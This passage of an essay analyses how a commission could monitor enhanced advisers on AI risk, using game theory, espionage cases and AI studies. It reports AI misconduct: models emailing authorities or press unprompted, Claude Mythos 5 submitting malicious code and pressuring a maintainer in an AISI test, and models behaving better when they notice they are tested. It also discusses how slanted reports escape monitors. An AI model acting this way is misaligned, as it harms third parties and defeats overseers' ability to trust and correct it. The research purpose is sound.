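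None of these experiments tested a temptation much like the adviser's. The players who cheated gained a little money for themselves, whereas an adviser would break the promise to save other people. A stronger conscience might make an adviser more likely to break it. Uri Gneezy and Sanjiv Erat (2012) found in *White Lies* that people lied more readily when the lie also benefited somebody else.

### Secrecy agreements

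Governments already rely on written promises. Fuchs signed a secrecy pledge when he joined the British atomic project, and Ellsberg had signed secrecy agreements before he copied the Pentagon Papers. Chelsea Manning had also signed such agreements before she gave American military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks in 2010, as had Edward Snowden before he revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2013.

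The agreements may still be useful. About four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, and very few of them are known to have leaked any. But a commission needs all of its advisers to keep their word. If each of thirty advisers has a 99% chance of keeping their word throughout a career, and their decisions are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will break it.

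Snowden denied breaking an oath. He said his oath was to the Constitution, and that he had kept it while the heads of the intelligence agencies had not. Someone who has made two promises can sincerely break one in the name of the other. Owens notes that if obligations can conflict, the considerations that a promise excludes may include other obligations, but if two promises exclude each other, neither determines which one to keep. A commission could reduce this risk by saying which duty comes first. It could ask advisers to swear never to slant advice, sabotage a system or build a forbidden one, while leaving them free to tell the appointing governments that the commission has misled them. A promise this narrow has fewer genuine exceptions, so an adviser can make it more honestly.

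### AI models trained to accept correction

AI developers face a version of the same problem and can test their answers. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when they are confident that they are right. They may object openly and refuse to take part, but not lie, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. The company wants the commitment to hold even if the model does not doubt its own judgment, whereas deference in the off-switch game depends on such doubt. It also wants people to be able to trust a model based on the evidence they have, which may be less than the model has. Anthropic acknowledges and accepts that a model that never undermines oversight will hold back in some cases where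 undermining it would be right.

Under its constitution, Claude should, for now, essentially rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in testing, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press when given evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct for models from several developers. The models' restraint depended too much on the wording of their instructions to count as a firm commitment yet. The rate of unrequested reports varied widely between model families, rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the model had other obvious things to do.

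A model's stated judgment may also differ from its conduct. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left it connected to the internet, and reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to situations they take to be real.

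## Monitoring advisers who know more than their monitors

A commission that cannot rely on its advisers' promises can try to monitor them. It has a fair chance of catching direct action, because engineers may find a planted fault, and somebody may notice the computers and electricity that a secret AI project needs. Slanted advice is much harder to detect, because a slanted report looks like an honest one unless the commissioners understand the subject as well as the adviser who wrote it.

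### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate studies several projects and recommends one. The superior also tries to learn about them, and if she succeeds and prefers another project, she overrules him. If she learns nothing and their aims are similar enough, she does best to approve his choice, because she could easily pick something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

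Let *E* be the chance that the commission understands the options for itself, and *e* the chance that the adviser does. Let *α* be the share of the best possible benefit that the commission gets, on average, from the adviser's favourite project. Leaving aside the effort of finding out, the commission can expect a share of

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*.

Suppose the commission understands one question in ten, the adviser understands nine in ten, and *α* is 0.8. The commission then gets about 75% of the best possible benefit, compared with 10% if it ignored the adviser, so approving what it doesn't understand is sensible. But the adviser in effect makes 81% of the decisions and the commission makes 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to choose.

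Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors have to agree before they can intervene. A commission that answers to twenty governments and rules on many difficult schemes could easily have all three problems. But closer supervision has drawbacks. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to do the research, and if their aims differ enough, he may tell her less because she could use the information against the project he wants.

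The commission could instead refuse everything it doesn't understand. It would never approve a fatal system on an adviser's word alone, but it would lose most of the benefit of having enhanced advisers. An adviser who wanted a system stopped would also get a refusal whenever the commissioners couldn't follow the report.

### How much a biased adviser can tell

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a decider can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something different. A survey with the same title (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes the standard case. The truth, *t*, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The decider wants to take the action *t*, while the adviser wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action they want and the action taken. Both know *b*, but the decider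 cannot check what the adviser says.

Suppose *t* is how strict the safeguards on an AI system should be, and the adviser always wants them 0.1 stricter than the commission would if it knew *t*. If the commission believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The commission would expect that and subtract 0.1, the adviser would then have a reason to add more, and the commission would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

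Reports in broad categories can still be informative. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can report "low" when the truth is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The commission responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from the two responses.

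In general, each category has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. The lowest category must have some width left, so *N* categories fit only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A bias of 0.05 allows at most three distinguishable messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. If the bias is 0.25 or more, no message can inform the decider. Even with a small bias, the commission may learn nothing, because if it ignores everything the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to say anything meaningful.

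The adviser's bias need not be selfish. An adviser who would stop a project over a 1% risk of extinction is biased relative to a commission that would accept 5%, even if both want humanity to survive. Unlike the commission in the model, a real one would not know the size of the bias and so would not know how much to discount the advice. The model may also underestimate how honest advisers are. *Communication with Multiple Senders*, by Vespa and Wilson, reports that in earlier laboratory experiments advisers told the truth more often than the theory predicts, and deciders believed them too readily. Honest advisers would make a commission's work easier, but a trusting commission would also be easier to mislead.

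Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a decider usually does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, unless the difference in aims is large compared with the decider's uncertainty. In the standard case, an adviser who decides always misses the decider's ideal by exactly the difference in aims, *b*. The table compares this with the typical (root-mean-square) error when the decider chooses after hearing the most informative advice possible.

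| Adviser's bias | Distinguishable messages | Typical error if the decider chooses after advice | Error if the adviser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The commission should keep the decision only when the bias exceeds about 0.29, by which point the advice is worthless. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the decider worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

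A commission has good reasons not to follow this recommendation. The calculation assumes that the commission knows the bias is small, and that errors are mild and equally bad in both directions, which is false if an error in one direction kills everybody. The commission's right to decide also doesn't rest only on making fewer mistakes. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's result for a decider who can limit how precise the expert's information is. A commission could, for instance, give its advisers only summaries of some test results, but this would leave them less to notice, and it employs enhanced advisers because they notice what others miss. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a related tension between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

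### Troop numbers in Syria

In December 2018 President Trump ordered American troops to leave Syria. The defense secretary, Jim Mattis, resigned, and so did Brett McGurk, the envoy to the coalition against Islamic State. James Jeffrey, the special envoy for Syria, also took over McGurk's post. Trump repeated the order in October 2019, but both times officials persuaded him to keep some troops there.

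Jeffrey explained how in a retirement interview, published in Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump’s Mideast Record* (2020). Each time, he said, officials had come up with "five better arguments" for staying. That was ordinary advice, which Trump could have rejected. But Jeffrey also said that his team was "always playing shell games" to keep its leaders from having a clear idea of how many troops were in Syria. Trump had agreed to leave roughly 200 in 2019, and Jeffrey said the real number was "a lot more than" that. Anonymous officials put it at about 900.

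Trump had the formal authority to decide how many soldiers stayed, but the officials who controlled the figures had much of the real authority. They didn't need unusual intelligence for this. Anyone with access could have checked the figure by counting the soldiers, whereas nobody can count the ways an alignment scheme might fail. But the figure was secret, so few people outside the government could have corrected it.

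Jeffrey regarded the outcome as a success, because the remaining troops kept Islamic State from recovering and denied territory to Russia and the Syrian government. He may have been right, but a president who believes 200 soldiers are at risk cannot properly decide whether to risk 900. Mattis and McGurk, who also opposed the withdrawal, resigned and left the decision with Trump. It isn't clear from the interview how far Trump was deceived and how far he didn't ask. A commission that gives an order and never checks the result would have the same problem.

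### Why penalties deter so little

A penalty deters someone who cares only about the expected results if

*qP* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *P* is the penalty and *G* is what the person expects to gain. For an enhanced adviser, *G* is the gain as the adviser sees it, and an adviser who expects a catastrophe sees an enormous one.

The threat of prison may not deter even a selfish adviser. Suppose an adviser has forty years left to live and believes that slanting one report would reduce the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. That reduction adds an expected four years to the adviser's own life. If the commission has a 10% chance of discovering the slant and the penalty is 20 years in prison, the expected loss is two years. The chance of detection would have to exceed 20% to deter this adviser. If the adviser cares equally about ten other people of the same age,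 the expected gain rises to 44 years, and even the certainty of life in prison, a loss of 40 years, would not be a sufficient deterrent.

Penalties can still discourage advisers from slanting reports for money, promotion or an easier life. But harsh penalties may punish the wrong people, because monitors who understand less than the adviser cannot easily tell a slanted report from a mistaken one. Suppose advisers slant 20 of every 1,000 reports, and an investigation catches 80% of these but also wrongly condemns 5% of the honest ones. It will accuse the writers of 16 slanted reports and 49 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the accused will be innocent. Good advisers might leave, or stop giving opinions they could not prove.

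Detection is more useful if it comes before the decision, because the commission can then disregard the slanted report and the adviser gains nothing from it. Discovery also costs the adviser the commission's trust. Let *L* be the harm that this loss of trust would do to the adviser's own cause. Shading a report is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*.

A detection rate above 50% is enough to deter the adviser if *L* is as large as *G*, but the rate has to exceed 80% if *L* is only a quarter of *G*. A prison sentence is equally bad for the adviser whatever the stakes, but *L* tends to grow with the stakes, because an adviser who fears a catastrophe needs the commission to believe the next warning. That need doesn't deter an adviser who thinks there will be no next warning. The commission also shouldn't threaten to ignore every warning from an adviser it has caught, because one of them may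 be true.

### A second team and cross-examination

The commission could ask a second, separate team of advisers the same question. Whether this helps depends mostly on how the teams' biases compare. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decider consults two biased experts one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they want to push the decision in the same direction, but it always helps if they want to push it in opposite directions. A team that favours stricter safeguards has no reason to expose another team that exaggerates the danger, but a team that favours weaker safeguards does.

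Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when a decision has several parts, two experts can usually reveal everything they know, however biased they are. Suppose one team is impartial about whether an alignment scheme is safe but exaggerates how long a halt on AI development can last. The other is impartial about the halt but biased about the scheme. The commission can listen to each team only on the question where that team is impartial. Neither team can then influence the decision on the question it wants to distort, so neither gains by lying. This doesn't work if both teams are biased in the same way on both questions.

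Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's idea in a laboratory. Two experts advised a decider about two issues, and the right answer was one of 129,600 equally likely points. In the easiest version, where each expert was biased on only one issue, just under a quarter of the deciders' choices were exactly right and many others were close. When each expert's bias affected both issues, deciders could still have worked out the right answer by comparing the recommendations across the issues, but they treated the issues separately and lost much of the information. A commission should therefore put each question to the team with the least at stake in it, instead of relying on being able to correct for the biases afterwards.

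Enhanced teams would probably share a bias. If two teams came out of the same enhancement programme and feared the same catastrophe, both would want to push the commission the same way, and their errors would probably be correlated. The commission could recruit some enhanced people who are sceptical of the danger. But Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, found that when experts' biases are private and some may be extreme, a decider who worries enough about the extreme ones may do better to consult one expert than two.

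An opposing team can also be wrong. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, reassess the secret evidence on Soviet strategy. The panel's members already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat. They predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had.

The commission therefore needs the teams to question each other as well as report. Krishna and Morgan found that experts with opposite biases can reveal the whole truth if the decider allows an extended debate with rebuttals. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a form of debate in which two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The models could support their arguments with quotations that a program checked against the text. Human judges who had not read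 the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

That is a large improvement for judges who knew much less than the debaters. But one debater always had the right answer, and the judges could rely on quotations that had been checked. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it once it is pointed out, and soft if they can't. Cross-examination helps most when it turns soft information into hard information. A commissioner can ask which assumption the conclusion depends on most and what result would change the adviser's mind, then order a test that could produce that result. If the adviser still answers that the scheme feels wrong to someone with a trained sense of the problem, the second team can only report whether it feels wrong to them too.

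### Recorded forecasts

The scored forecasts a commission needs to measure its advisers' calibration can also expose an adviser who repeatedly shades estimates. Suppose an adviser correctly believes that each of 20 faults has a 10% chance of appearing in the next round of tests, but reports 40% for each. About two faults will appear, compared with the eight expected from the reported figures. If 40% were right and the faults were independent, two or fewer would appear in less than one in 250 such sets. This record doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest but badly calibrated adviser would produce the same numbers, but the commission should discount the adviser's figures either way.

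Smaller slants take much longer to find. If the adviser reports 15% instead of 10%, the commission needs roughly 200 settled forecasts to notice the difference with any confidence. A single forecast proves almost nothing, so the commission is unlikely to catch an adviser who is dishonest only about one decisive question. That adviser's otherwise excellent record will make the commission more trusting when the question comes up.

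Governments can keep such records on real advice. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of more than 1,500 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. But analysts who forecast foreign elections and wars soon find out whether they were right, while an adviser who predicts that an AI scheme will fail may not. Such an adviser should therefore also forecast results the commission will see soon, such as those of the next tests or of another laboratory's attempt to repeat them. If the adviser's general theory of why the scheme will fail is right, it should yield some good short-term forecasts.

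### Advisers who watch one another

Enhanced advisers could understand one another's work better than any commissioner could, which makes them the obvious people to check it. But when several people could each deal with a problem, all of them may leave it to somebody else. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

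AI agents show a similar pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both requirements was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

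Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview built programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working safely in teams.

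On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but less on the second task. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements.

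These agents were all Claude models, and none was hiding anything from the others. Human advisers would add loyalty to the problem, as when Theodore Hall's former roommate kept quiet about his contact with a Soviet agent. Still, the study suggests that a commission should name one person to check each report as a whole, and record that the check took place, rather than simply tell thirty advisers to monitor one another. It should be careful about letting an enhanced adviser change any part of a system, because that adviser would also be well placed to sabotage it. The person in charge of safety could have the power to stop work but need somebody else's agreement to change anything.

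### The two-person rule

American rules require at least two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. To launch a land-based missile, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both.

This approach doesn't depend on what an adviser believes is at stake. An adviser who is certain that a system will kill everyone still cannot change its code alone if the computer accepts changes only from two people. Among thirty advisers who are each 99% reliable, there is a 26% chance that at least one is willing to commit a breach. Requiring two people lowers the chance of a breach to about 4% if a willing adviser can look for a partner, and to about 0.15% if the commission assigns fixed partners by lot. But if partners share the same fears, so that a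 willing adviser's partner is also willing 30% of the time, the chance with fixed partners rises to about 4%.

Nobody is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority, but very few people would ever want to, so this is weak evidence that the rule works. The rule also depends on people carrying out their checks. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people who should have checked for live warheads didn't, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

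Enhanced advisers make it harder to meet the requirement that each person can recognise the other's errors. An unenhanced guard could see that an adviser had edited a file but might not understand what the edit did. The second person would have to be enhanced too, preferably from a different team. It would be simpler to give advisers no access to the working system. They could study a copy, while ordinary engineers built the real one from written instructions and refused any step they could not understand. The commission could also put someone else in control of the large numbers of chips that an advanced AI system needs, so that no adviser could secretly build such a system. These precautions would slow the work and probably rule out some good designs.

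Locks cannot prevent an adviser from writing a slanted report, and two signatures show only that two advisers were willing to send it. The commission can limit how much depends on any one report by approving a system in stages and ensuring that ordinary engineers can test and reverse each stage before the next begins. It cannot do this when releasing a system that nobody could switch off afterwards, so that decision would still depend heavily on whether the advisers had told the commission the truth.
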